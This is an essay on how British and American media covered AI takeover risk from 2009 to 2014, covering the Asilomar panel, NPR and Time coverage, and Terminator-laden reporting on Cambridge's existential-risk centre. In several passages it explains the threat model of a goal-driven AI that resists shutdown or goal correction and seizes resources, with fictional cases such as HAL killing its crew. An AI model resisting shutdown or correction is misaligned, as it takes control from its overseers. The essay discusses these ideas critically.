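# How the media presented AI as a threat to human survival, 2009 to 2014

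## What was the public told about machine takeover before 2009?

Between 2009 and 2014, newspapers, broadcasters and magazines in Britain and the United States took up the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day bring humanity to an end. Until then, the idea had belonged mostly to science fiction and a few small institutes. A new research centre at Cambridge made headlines with it in 2012, and two years later news outlets around the world repeated warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Most of the audience had already heard of rebellious machines through nearly ninety years of plays and films, and a smaller number of serious warnings had reached the press well before 2009.

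### The terms and the argument

Machine takeover means machines gaining control over humanity's future, whether or not they are hostile or conscious. It is one possible existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out that category in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he complained that some of the gravest dangers in it had gone almost unrecognised. Other existential risks, such as an asteroid impact, don't involve machines. A takeover that left everyone alive but without a say in anything important could still be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could permanently lose most of its potential.

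These writers worry about superintelligence, a machine intellect that far exceeds humans in nearly every field. The usual account of how one might arrive comes from a 1965 passage by the British mathematician I. J. Good, which *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) reprints. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Its successors would be better again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. When Time magazine quoted the passage years later, it ended the quotation just before that condition.

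"Singularity" is the popular name for a point after which machine intelligence changes the world in ways no one can predict. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge traced the word to the computing pioneer John von Neumann, though he thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress rather than superhuman minds. Vinge considered the physical extinction of the human race a possible result. The inventor Ray Kurzweil welcomed the singularity, which he described in *The Singularity* (2001) as a merger of human and machine intelligence.

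The argument is that a capable machine could be dangerous without being malicious. Suppose engineers build a program that searches for the plan that scores highest on a goal they have written down, and it searches far better than they can. If the goal leaves out something people care about, the highest-scoring plan may destroy it. Bostrom's example, which Burden retells, is a system told to make as many paperclips as possible. Converting the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory yields more paperclips than any plan that spares them. The system could also make more paperclips by stopping its operators from switching it off and by acquiring more material and computing power. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro observed that steps like these help with almost any goal, so a system could resist shutdown even if nobody had told it to protect itself. Bostrom thinks greater intelligence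 would not fix the goal either, because a system can be good at planning whatever its aim.

One weakness of the argument is that it treats the machine as a consistent maximiser. Burden points out that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, do not obviously behave that way. But even a reader who doubts the argument can use it to check a news story. The argument does not depend on consciousness, hatred or metal bodies, so a reporter who presents one of those as the source of the danger is describing a different argument.

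### How a news story frames a danger

Reporters frame a problem by selecting and emphasising some aspects of it to convey what it is, what causes it, how to judge it and what to do about it. Those four functions come from Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), an article that tried to unify the social sciences' loose uses of the word. Entman's best-known illustration is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Of those told that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble. Of those told that 400 people would die under it, which is the same outcome, 22 per cent chose it.

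An invented headline, "Stop reckless labs before their robots rise up, professor warns", performs all four of Entman's framing functions: the problem is a robot uprising, the cause is the laboratories, "reckless" is a moral judgement on them, and the remedy is to stop them. The same interview could appear under the headline "Computers may do what we ask instead of what we mean". The problem is then a badly written goal, the cause is an engineering difficulty, and there is no villain and, so far, no remedy. Entman allows for this, since a frame need not perform all four functions. Both headlines could be fair to something the professor said, but a reader of the first will probably never learn that a machine could do harm without rising up. Entman held that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes.

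Framing is distinct from agenda-setting, which is getting a subject noticed. An editor who runs a story about robots every week puts robots on the agenda, whatever the stories contain. The two can work against each other, since a run of jokes about killer robots would make machine takeover familiar but hard to take seriously.

The frame in a text doesn't determine what readers take from it. Entman stressed that readers bring their own stored clusters of ideas, and that a writer can make a point stand out by tying it to a familiar cultural symbol. The culture already had many symbols of machine takeover.

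### The plots that audiences knew

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first staged in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Its Robots are manufactured workers made of artificial flesh. They are harmless until a scientist makes some of them more like humans by giving them the ability to feel. The Robots then come to resent their servitude and kill every human but one.

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship. The astronauts catch it in an apparent error and plan to disconnect it, and it kills all but one of them because it puts the mission above their lives. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles and seals it against interference, so that no human weakness can start a war. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and imposes peace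 by nuclear blackmail. This is roughly the job it was built to do, but its makers have no way to take back control. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game. The computer isn't seeking power, but it can't tell the game from a war, and the military has given it a role in launching real missiles.

In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet comes to see all people as a threat, starts a nuclear war and sends humanoid machines to kill the survivors. The danger is a hostile machine with weapons. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won a war and farm human bodies for energy while a simulated world keeps people's minds occupied. These machines are dangerous because they need people, which is almost the reverse of the paperclip case, where people are merely in the way.

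HAL, Colossus and the computer in *WarGames* had already brought something fairly close to the wrong-goal argument into popular culture, and none of the three plots depends on the machine hating people. Shahar Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024) gives two reasons why fiction is a poor guide here. Writers have to entertain, which favours extremes over complications, and they feel pressure to give AI a body, since a robot is easier to show than an algorithm or a network. Avin sees the same pressure in the illustrations beside news articles. A metal skeleton with red eyes makes a better picture than a cabinet of circuits, and newspapers used it heavily after 2009.

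### Warnings outside fiction

Good published his passage for specialists, and it probably reached few others in 1965, although he later advised Kubrick on *2001*. Vinge quotes him as thinking it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, and sceptics found it easiest to reply by citing failed forecasts of this kind. Around 2001 the Zurich AI researcher Rolf Pfeifer dismissed talk of enslavement by power-hungry robots as the work of self-appointed prophets. He noted that Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had also predicted in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years.

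*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in the April issue of Wired, seems to have been the first of these warnings to become a news event itself. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had written much of an early version of the Unix operating system. He wrote that his alarm began with a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which included a passage arguing that people would hand over one decision after another because machines decided better. Eventually the system would be too complex for people to run without the machines, and switching them off would amount to suicide. This could happen without people surrendering power or machines seizing it. Joy was disturbed to discover on the next page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, but he still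 found the reasoning hard to dismiss.

He added a second route, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which robot industries in a free market would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Joy himself argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology (the building of devices at the scale of molecules) might all copy themselves, so that one bot could become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once.

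Joy's essay performs all four of Entman's functions. Joy defines the problem as extinction or something near it, and names the causes as self-replication, commercial pressure and knowledge that small groups can use. He holds scientists responsible, including himself, and his remedy is "relinquishment", giving up certain lines of research. Machine intelligence is one of three threats in the essay, and Joy's case rests mainly on drift, competition and copying rather than on the wrong-goal argument.

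John Markoff (2000), reporting on the essay on 13 March, treated it as news because of who had written it. Warnings about runaway technology were old, he wrote, but they had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, and Joy was a leading figure of the computer industry. Joy told him that many people had seen all this as science fiction and so had not taken it seriously. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave from his post as Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology. By October a local newspaper in New Jersey was introducing Joy's argument under the question "Star Trek or Terminator?" (Dixon, 2000, *Manifest Technology*).

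Hawking's first round of headlines on the subject came in September 2001, thirteen years before the statements that made him its best-known voice. The German magazine Focus had interviewed him. Its news hook, the current event that gives an editor a reason to run a story now, was his forthcoming book *The Universe in a Nutshell*, since IT World Canada noted that the interview appeared together with an introduction to it. Other papers then took very different stories from the same few sentences:

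- The Observer had Paton Walsh's *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking* (2001).
- The Independent made it a story about genetics, in Carrell's *Hawking: it's time for GM people* (2001).
- In the New Zealand Herald, Jeremy Rees wrote of a "Terminator-style future" and brought in Arnold Schwarzenegger.
- A report from Berlin, *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001), opened with the news that the machines were coming.

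Within two weeks, Angelica, the editor of Kurzweil's website, complained in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over* (2001) that something had been lost when Hawking's words were translated from English into German and back. She had asked him for the original text. In it, he wrote that genetic engineering would be slow, because one must wait about 18 years to see the effect of a change, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over", and said it was urgent to connect computers directly to the brain.

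The complaint is fair about emphasis, but its charge of misquotation is overstated. Kurzweil had an interest in the matter because he had already called Hawking's genetic proposal unrealistic, and Angelica had announced that he would answer it on CNN. Carrell and Jeremy Rees both mentioned the link between brain and computer, though lower down in their articles. The danger was in Hawking's own text, but the robots in the Observer's headline came from the interviewer, who had asked whether "robot beings" or genetically improved humans were more likely to succeed mankind. Hawking gave little reason why computers would take over beyond the speed at which they were improving. Six weeks later, he told the Daily Telegraph that biology worried him more in the long term and that a man-made virus might destroy humanity, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Humans are done for, says Hawking* (2001).

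Television programmes listed machine takeover among other possible catastrophes. A History channel programme in December 2004 sorted doomsday threats into the "very real", such as nuclear arsenals, the controversial, and the "futuristic", which included robots and cyborgs. On 30 August 2006 the American network ABC broadcast "Last Days on Earth", a special edition of its news magazine 20/20. TheTVDB's episode entry, *Last Days On Earth* (2015), lists seven possible catastrophes, including "artificial intelligence taking over", and names Hawking among the guests. Video Detective's *The Last Days on Earth* names the AI researcher Hugo de Garis as another speaker. The programme counted down from the least likely danger to the most likely, and machine takeover came early. A reviewer for the religious website Beliefnet, who judged none of the scenarios very probable, wrote about exploding stars,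 supervolcanoes and an asteroid scenario that had quietened the room, but did not mention machines. The astronomer Phil Plait took part in a similar show on the SciFi channel. In *Doomsday review*, he judged that show mostly accurate but singled out the robot uprising as not worth much worry.

The media also covered the singularity as a hopeful prospect. In August 2004 Popular Science ran an article on how science-fiction writers such as Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross struggled to extrapolate past it. A reader with the username foobsr shared the article on the technology site Slashdot under the title *The Singularity Blinds Sci-Fi*. The following year the Boston public radio station WBUR broadcast a conversation with Kurzweil about the coming merger of humans and machines, titled *Rise of the Machines* (2005), which was also the subtitle of the third Terminator film (2003). Other scientists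 kept their distance from the subject. In his popular book *Our Final Century* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the visionary fringe and likened belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. In 2012 he co-founded the Cambridge centre.

By the end of 2006, an American who followed the news could have come across the idea of machine takeover in a technology magazine, in the words of the world's most famous physicist, and on network television. The reports of the early 2010s did not introduce the idea, but by then the people giving the warning had changed, and so had reporters' understanding of what the warning was about.

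## How did radio, television and magazines report the subject from 2009 to 2011?

The first large story of these years came from inside the AI profession. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel on where AI might lead in the long term. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. In its description of the project, AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences", and named Good, Vinge and popular films as sources of those concerns. Nineteen of the 25 panellists, all established researchers, met in late February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

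### The Asilomar panel on the front page

The panellists met in private, and in July they began to talk about the meeting. The programme of a conference in Pasadena, IJCAI (2009), lists a one-hour session about the study on 15 July. Ten days later, The New York Times published *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) by John Markoff, who had reported on Joy's essay in 2000. The paper ran the article on its front page.

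Markoff opened with a robot that could find an electrical socket and recharge itself, computer viruses that nobody could stop, and Predator drones. The newspaper captioned a photograph of the robot "Servant now, master later?" In his second paragraph Markoff described the researchers as "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI, and as debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. He did not report until the sixth paragraph that they had generally discounted the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might spring up spontaneously from the internet. The headline was about an outcome that most of the panel doubted. Much of the rest of the article covered dangers the researchers did take seriously, such as weapons that kill without a human decision and criminals who use synthetic speech to pass as someone else.

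The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published their account, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, in August, too late for Markoff to have read it. They reported "deep enthusiasm and optimism" among the panellists and "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and any large-scale loss of control. They also wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace of advance somewhat disappointing, whereas the researchers Markoff described were alarmed by it.

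The two accounts also differ over the choice of Asilomar. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975, during a moratorium on some of their own experiments, to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. Markoff described the new meeting as a deliberate echo of that one and suggested that it "could be pivotal". The chairs accepted the comparison with regard to scientists' social responsibility, but said they had picked the site mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and that nothing in AI was as urgent as the situation in 1975. They wanted researchers to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and to direct attention to nearer problems such as privacy, malicious software that learns, and legal liability for harm done by autonomous systems.

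The differences are mostly of emphasis. Markoff did report the scepticism, and he had some basis for writing about limits, since AAAI had asked the panel to consider guidelines for research. The chairs had an interest in reassuring people about their profession. They recommended telling the public the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort", but they never gave those reasons, and AAAI's page on the project lists no later report that does.

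At least one panellist, David McAllester, was much less sceptical than the summary of the panel's "overall" view. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, discussed the singularity with the blogger at Computational Complexity. He would not commit himself to a date, but he said that it could come within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. Neither Markoff nor the panel's chairs mentioned his opinion. The blogger, who knew several panellists, still thought Markoff's story read a bit like bad science fiction.

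In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced that long-running project back to the panel. In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that panellists had generally favoured careful study without urgent action. He wrote that warnings about risk had come from outside the field of AI and that panellists had found them too alarmist.

### Eight minutes on NPR

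The Singularity Institute was the best organised of those outsiders. This Californian non-profit was founded in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. It turned to the risks only some years later, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. On 11 January 2011 *All Things Considered*, the afternoon news programme of the American public radio network NPR, broadcast a report of about eight minutes by Martin Kaste on the institute and its ideas. Its title, "The Singularity: Humanity's Last Invention?", rephrased Good's old claim as a question.

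Kaste began and ended his report in an apartment in Berkeley. The scientists Markoff covered had met at Asilomar, a conference centre with a famous history, and its name makes listeners think of a profession at work. An apartment suggests a group of friends with an unusual belief. The choice was honest enough, since the institute was small and had no laboratory to visit, but listeners got an impression of the speakers' standing from the setting before they heard any argument.

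The item also used clips from *2001* and *The Terminator*. On radio, a familiar film voice is a quick way to let listeners hear a machine that doesn't exist. The *2001* clip was more apt, because HAL's story is much closer than Skynet's to the argument about badly chosen goals. Kaste fairly warned listeners that the institute's people hated it when others quoted *The Terminator*, but only after listeners had heard the quotation.

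Keefe Roedersheimer and Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke for the idea. Yudkowsky, a co-founder and research fellow of the institute, was quoted once, using the phrase "intergalactic civilization". His usual argument has several steps, from what a goal is to why a capable system would pursue the wrong one. A news item of this length had room for his conclusion about the far future but not for much of the reasoning behind it, and without that reasoning the phrase sounds like science fiction.

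The item then turned to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal and a donor to the institute. A rich investor's support suggests to listeners that somebody with a record of good judgement takes the matter seriously, though Thiel's record was in business and he had no particular standing on whether machines could improve themselves. Horvitz, the only leading AI researcher of the four, came near the end, and his doubts carried the authority of the field. But he had also convened a panel on the subject, and a listener might reasonably wonder why a sceptic had done so. Kaste then returned to the apartment, so listeners were left with an impression of the believers rather than of the disagreement.

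The institute's president was pleased with the broadcast, but Singularity Hub, a website enthusiastic about such technology, objected to it. On LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded, the user arundelo shared the item in a post titled *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI* (2011), and readers close to the institute argued about whether it had helped. One thought that Kaste had taken the idea more seriously than earlier reporters had, and welcomed the suggestion that mainstream researchers were starting to think about possible dangers even if the institute was on the fringe. The same reader disliked the phrase "intergalactic civilization", but another replied that it would attract far more people than an academic treatment would. A third complained that the item had opened with HAL, and called this generalising from fictional evidence.

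One commenter guessed that AAAI saw the institute as "amateur upstarts" who were spreading fear about everyone else's work, and quoted an AI researcher who accused the institute of making AI code look like a nuclear warhead and so endangering his funding. Another thought that talk of the end of the world would make many listeners picture the institute's staff in tinfoil hats, and suggested starting with mass unemployment instead. People who accepted the argument disagreed about whether its strangeness put people off or attracted them, but these are the opinions of a few sympathisers and don't show what NPR's ordinary audience made of the item.

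The AI researcher in Kaste's 2011 NPR report doubted the warning. When Kaste (2025) returned to the subject for NPR in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, the introduction attributed the warning to "some AI researchers".

### Quiz machines, prophets and a longer conversation

The SETI Institute, a Californian organisation that searches for signs of life beyond Earth, produced a weekly science show called *Are We Alone*, later renamed *Big Picture Science*. Its hosts interviewed Yudkowsky at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, apparently in 2007, judging by the guest list. In its summary of the episode, *Big Picture Science* said that machines would "wake up" and might turn people into "protoplasmic peons", and claimed that many experts agreed a laptop would be smarter than its owner within a few decades. The Asilomar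 panellists would probably have disagreed. The joke about waking up also makes consciousness the turning point, although the argument about goals does not require machines to be conscious.

The same producers also presented the singularity without any threat. Are We Alone's *Do Computers Byte?* (2011), a repeat broadcast eight days before Kaste's item, included "the Singularity sensation of humans merging with machines" alongside a segment on an ancient Greek computer.

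Television gave reporters a new reason to cover the subject in February 2011, when Watson, a computer that IBM had built to answer quiz questions, beat two champions on the American programme *Jeopardy!* One of them, Ken Jennings, wrote beneath his last answer that he welcomed "our new computer overlords", a joke adapted from *The Simpsons*. Watson had no goals beyond the quiz and no way to act outside it, but the joke linked a real machine to the old story of machines taking over. The following month Big Picture Science (2011) built an episode around the result. An AI expert told listeners that it was time to make peace with their computers because the machines were coming, while a man who had competed against a computer said that machines would never beat the human mind. The quiz was weak evidence for either claim, because it showed that a machine could handle puns and general knowledge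 at speed, but not whether a machine could apply that kind of ability to any problem.

Television documentaries tended to present dramatic predictions rather than debate them. Hugo de Garis, who had appeared in ABC's list of catastrophes in 2006, predicted that a war over whether to build godlike machines, which he called "artilects", would kill billions of people. A viewer's account of his appearance in a Discovery Channel documentary in 2000, archived under *Hugo de Garis*, describes a nuclear bomb, human skulls and a ruined landscape, intercut with de Garis looking serious beside his "Brain Machine". He told the audience that people often asked whether he was some sort of Frankenstein, and that he thought he was. In January 2011 the History channel featured him in *Prophets of Doom*, where he spoke about AI alongside men who expected collapse from causes such as shortages of oil and water.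 The programme presented AI as one of several possible disasters, but its title encouraged viewers to judge de Garis as a prophet. His forecast was also mainly about people fighting one another, so it did not represent the Singularity Institute's concerns well.

Public radio listeners did not hear a fuller statement of that worry until 30 December of the following year, when Philosophy Talk first broadcast *Turbo-Charging the Mind* (2012). Its hosts, the Stanford philosophers John Perry and Ken Taylor, recorded it before an audience in Berkeley. Perry described the effect of the films more plainly than most people did in these years. He said at the start that the prospect of superintelligent machines sounded frightening, but that it also sounded like science fiction, "so it's not so frightening".

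The programme also used film clips, from *I, Robot* and *The Matrix*, but the reporter Caitlin Esch played them to Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute and had him criticise them. He objected that films give robots human emotions or suddenly give them a soul, and that the machines in *The Matrix* are much too slow. He said writers present AIs as "essentially human agents in a box". He was also more cheerful about the future than listeners to Kaste's item might have expected from someone at the institute, and thought engineers might leave out the parts of a mind that make people do nasty things.

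Anna Salamon, a research fellow at the institute, then answered questions. Perry asked whether smart machines were close or just science fiction, and she said neither. When he reminded her that past predictions about AI had failed, she said he shouldn't believe smart machines were just around the corner now either, although she found it hard to rule out. She defined intelligence as "cross-domain optimization power", the ability to rearrange the world to meet one's goals in many fields. The chess computer Deep Blue could do this only on a chessboard. By that definition, Watson is in the same category as Deep Blue, and a machine doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous.

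Perry suggested that, since designers supply the goal of a mousetrap, they should also make sure that an intelligent machine has our goal and cannot invent a stupid one of its own, "like eating humans". Salamon agreed that this was what the institute wanted, but said that a superintelligence with our goals looks substantially harder to design than one with arbitrary goals, so people might build the second kind without meaning to. She compared the harder task to wanting the first bomb that ever explodes to explode in the shape of an elephant. Correcting the goal afterwards might not work, because many systems would resist a change to their goals, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill because he doesn't want people to die.

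Taylor pressed her on whether a machine has any goals of its own. He pointed out that people assign a thermostat its function, whereas he had set himself the goal of getting through the show. His doubt was reasonable, and the strength of the Gandhi comparison depends on the answer. Philosophy Talk let both sides argue the point and did not present either as eccentric.

### The year man becomes immortal

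Throughout this period, the hopeful version of the singularity got more prominent coverage than the threatening one. Five weeks after Markoff's front-page story, Marketplace's *The Singularity explained* (2009) told American public radio listeners that Kurzweil expected humans and machines to merge within the century. Its guest came from *The Futurist* magazine, and the summary of the broadcast describes people taking "remarkable computing power into our own bodies" without mentioning control of the machines. That December, the men's magazine GQ put the singularity on its cover, under a picture of the singer Rihanna, with the line "It's Almost Here – Now Things Get Really Freaky".

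Time's issue of 21 February 2011 carried a cover story on the singularity by Lev Grossman. Big Think's *Will You Live Forever?* noted that every edition worldwide ran the same cover line, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Grossman wrote that the singularity sounded like science fiction but was no more science fiction than a weather forecast. The Foresight Institute, which had promoted such technologies for years, quoted the passage in *Time magazine cover article on the Singularity, Ray Kurzweil, AI, and nanotechnology* and was grateful for the "generally favorable coverage". The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011) said that the topic had moved from the fringe to the mainstream that day.

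Grossman's *2045* (2011) profiles Kurzweil and ties his forecast closely to his life. Kurzweil's father had died of heart disease at 58. Kurzweil inherited the predisposition, developed diabetes, and by the time of the profile was taking up to 200 pills and supplements a day, hoping to live long enough to benefit from what he predicted. Grossman then gives Kurzweil's timetable, in which engineers work out how the brain functions by the mid-2020s, computers reach human-level intelligence by the end of that decade, and the singularity comes in 2045. Kurzweil derived all three dates by extending curves of technical progress.

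Grossman reported that biologists doubted software could reproduce the chemistry of a brain, and that Kurzweil conceded nothing to them and challenged them to name a mechanism that a computer could not model. Grossman also listed the annihilation of humanity by computers among the possible outcomes, and he reported Kurzweil's admission that some risk would always remain, because nobody knew what an advanced AI would choose to do. But these passages appeared inside a long article, while Time put the promise of immortality on its cover.

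Other journalists could still present the same material as a threat. The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* lists five predictions from Grossman's profile under a warning that our species "may become obsolete by 2045".

Kurzweil's record also made writers more patient with him than the people in the Berkeley apartment could expect them to be. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, the public radio host Brooke Gladstone told him that writers usually said his ideas sounded insane, but that he was really smart and had created revolutionary things, so perhaps they shouldn't be dismissed. Kurzweil replied that he had been making predictions for thirty years and that they had held up very well. Yudkowsky had no inventions, so a reporter who wanted to vouch for his idea had to mention Thiel's money.

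### What the two frames left out

Horvitz and Selman noted in 2009 that popular expectations of AI tended towards utopia or catastrophe. They associated the first with Kurzweil and the second with novels and films. By 2011 reporters had a type of person to write about for each, the inventor who promised eternal life and the eccentric outsider who warned of doom. Either could make a good story, and in both the audience mainly had to decide whether to trust the man.

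The story of the outsiders depended on a clear division between them and the profession. McAllester's opinion would have blurred that division, and neither Markoff's article nor Kaste's item mentioned him. The sceptics at Asilomar also agreed that more research was worth doing on ways to understand and check the behaviour of complex computer systems, so as to "minimize unexpected outcomes". Some of them wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely it was. Though still far from Yudkowsky's position, these views suggest that the quarrel was less dramatic than one between prophets and scientists, and mostly about probability and urgency.

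Time gave a precise date for immortality, although the panel's chairs had written less than two years earlier that progress in their field was slower than its scientists had hoped. The magazine also presented the danger as what a new kind of being might decide to do with us. It left out the possibility that engineers might make a mistake in specifying what the machine was for. Good's condition about docility, which Time cut, concerned the same problem. Salamon's example of the elephant-shaped bomb applies as much to people who want a machine to cure ageing as to those who fear that it will kill everyone.

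## Why did reporters use The Terminator to explain a research centre?

In 2011 a reporter could still present the people warning of a machine takeover as a few friends in a Berkeley apartment, but by November 2012 they included two Cambridge professors. The three founders of the proposed Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) were Huw Price, the university's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society; and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped found the internet phone service Skype. None of them was an AI researcher, but they had a standing the Singularity Institute lacked. News outlets around the world reported their proposal, many with a picture of a film robot.

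### From the announcement to the headlines

Price met Tallinn by chance. Tallinn told him that, in his pessimistic moments, he considered an accident with AI a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer, and Price was intrigued to hear this from someone who knew the industry. He introduced Tallinn to Rees, who had written about catastrophic risks for years. In February 2012 Tallinn lectured on AI risk at Cambridge. According to *The intelligence stairway*, a page from the university's Centre for Science and Policy, he made a strong case for policymakers to take it seriously.

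The University of Cambridge announced the proposal on Sunday 25 November. Its press office began with I. J. Good's "last invention" and, like Time the year before, left out his condition that the machine be docile. The announcement listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change "and even artificial intelligence", but most of it was about AI. Reporters who made AI the main subject were following the university's emphasis. Price compared humanity to gorillas, which are dying out because humans control their environment to suit human needs, not because humans are hostile to them. He said that nobody could predict such an outcome with certainty, and that this was a reason to study it.

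The Sunday Times seems to have been one of the first newspapers to cover the centre. In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a discussion on LessWrong, a project manager at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote that the institute was not too impressed with the report. He said the more controversial statements were the journalist's own thoughts, though a reader who skimmed the article could miss that.

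The news agencies had the story the same day. For the Associated Press, Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, quoted Price on the danger of "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". BBC News printed the same words and credited them to an interview with another agency, AFP. Either Price gave both agencies the same sentences or BBC News named the wrong one. Within two days Google News was listing 119 sources. The headlines included:

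- "Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied" (BBC News)
- "'Terminator centre' to open at Cambridge University" (apparently the Daily Mail)
- "Hasta la vista, humanity... Will robots wipe out mankind like Terminators?" (Metro)
- "Cambridge boffins fear 'Pandora's Unboxing' and RISE of the MACHINES" (The Register)

The story spread quickly. In New Zealand, Satherley's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* (2012) began with the film's future war between human survivors and machines, set in 2029, before turning to Cambridge. In India, Millennium Post had published a news agency report, *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012), by the early morning of 27 November. The Indian Panorama's similar report, *Cambridge to study risks posed by robots*, was credited to the Daily Mail and described Arnold Schwarzenegger's character as "a homicidal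 robot".

### How the robots got into the story

BBC News' *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of a Terminator, but its second sentence gave the centre's subjects as biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change. Dice's *Cambridge University vs. Skynet* quoted the centre's homepage, which named progress in AI first and biotechnology next. BBC News therefore seems to have left AI, the one subject that matched its headline, out of its list.

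Price had told reporters that "dismissing the concerns is dangerous", since nobody knew how serious the risks were or how soon they might arrive. BBC News wrote that the scientists thought it "dangerous" to dismiss concerns of a potential robot uprising. It quoted only the word "dangerous", and Price did not mention an uprising in his published remarks that week.

Other outlets built on this version. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) cited the BBC and added "Terminator style". SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012) reported that Price himself had warned about a robot uprising in an interview with AFP. It also called the BBC's four subjects the "four greatest threats" to humanity. Other outlets were using that phrase for AI, climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology,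 but SiliconANGLE's four threats did not include AI, even though its headline mentioned "Terminator".

Tallinn's remark about cancer similarly changed from a description of his own mood into a prediction about the reader. In the university's announcement, a friend reported it as a feeling Tallinn had in pessimistic moments. The Register's text still described it as something he sometimes felt, but its headline included the line "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer". The games site The Escapist then based *What Will Kill You First, Cancer or Robots?* on The Register's story, and ended its own headline with "Probably Robots".

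Some journalists did not use the Terminator. *Will machines kill mankind?* (Legge, 2012), in the Independent, used much the same quotations as Hui, under a picture of a Toyota robot playing the violin. *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012), in New Scientist, opened by saying that the end was not nigh, and listed "robots that escape our control" with nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change. The science-fiction site io9 made Price's point in a brief, amusing and accurate headline, *A robot overlord's most dangerous quality is not necessarily malevolence*.

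One LessWrong reader checked the 16 news stories collected in the thread and found that eight had a picture from the Terminator films and eleven mentioned the Terminator in the text. Only New Scientist's had neither a Terminator picture nor a reference to HAL or Schwarzenegger. Somebody had picked these stories because they were interesting, so they are not a fair sample of the 119, but the count suggests that reporters normally used the film to tell the story. The Guardian even put a reference to it above an article by Rees that mentioned no films.

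### What the film supplied

The Terminator gave editors a way to illustrate the story. The centre had no staff, building or results to photograph, and the danger was a kind of program that nobody had yet written. The university offered a picture of the three founders, but most readers already knew what the Terminator looked like.

The film also has a villain and a plot that a reporter can explain quickly. BBC News explained in one sentence that Skynet had "gained self-awareness and fought back". Price's argument takes longer to explain because the reader has to imagine a machine that ruins the world for people while pursuing some other goal. Hui explained it in two short paragraphs. She wrote that computers might start directing resources towards their own goals at the expense of human concerns, and compared this with the way people have spread across the planet and used up what other animals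 depend on.

*The Terminator* also let reporters joke. Metro's *Hasta la vista, humanity... Will robots wipe out mankind like Terminators?* asked readers whether they could really envisage "an army of mechanical Arnie clones", then admitted that it was tempting to be pithy about the predictions. The Next Web used the phrase "believe it or not" when it told readers about the centre. A joke lets a reporter repeat an odd claim without appearing to believe it or checking whether it is true. Metro's feature included a graphic about film robots but interviewed only one person, Massimo Barbato, a writer on AI. He predicted that a robot uprising would probably begin as a computer virus. He also said that every science fiction scenario was possible, and that an intelligence explosion might revive the global economy.

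### What the film changed

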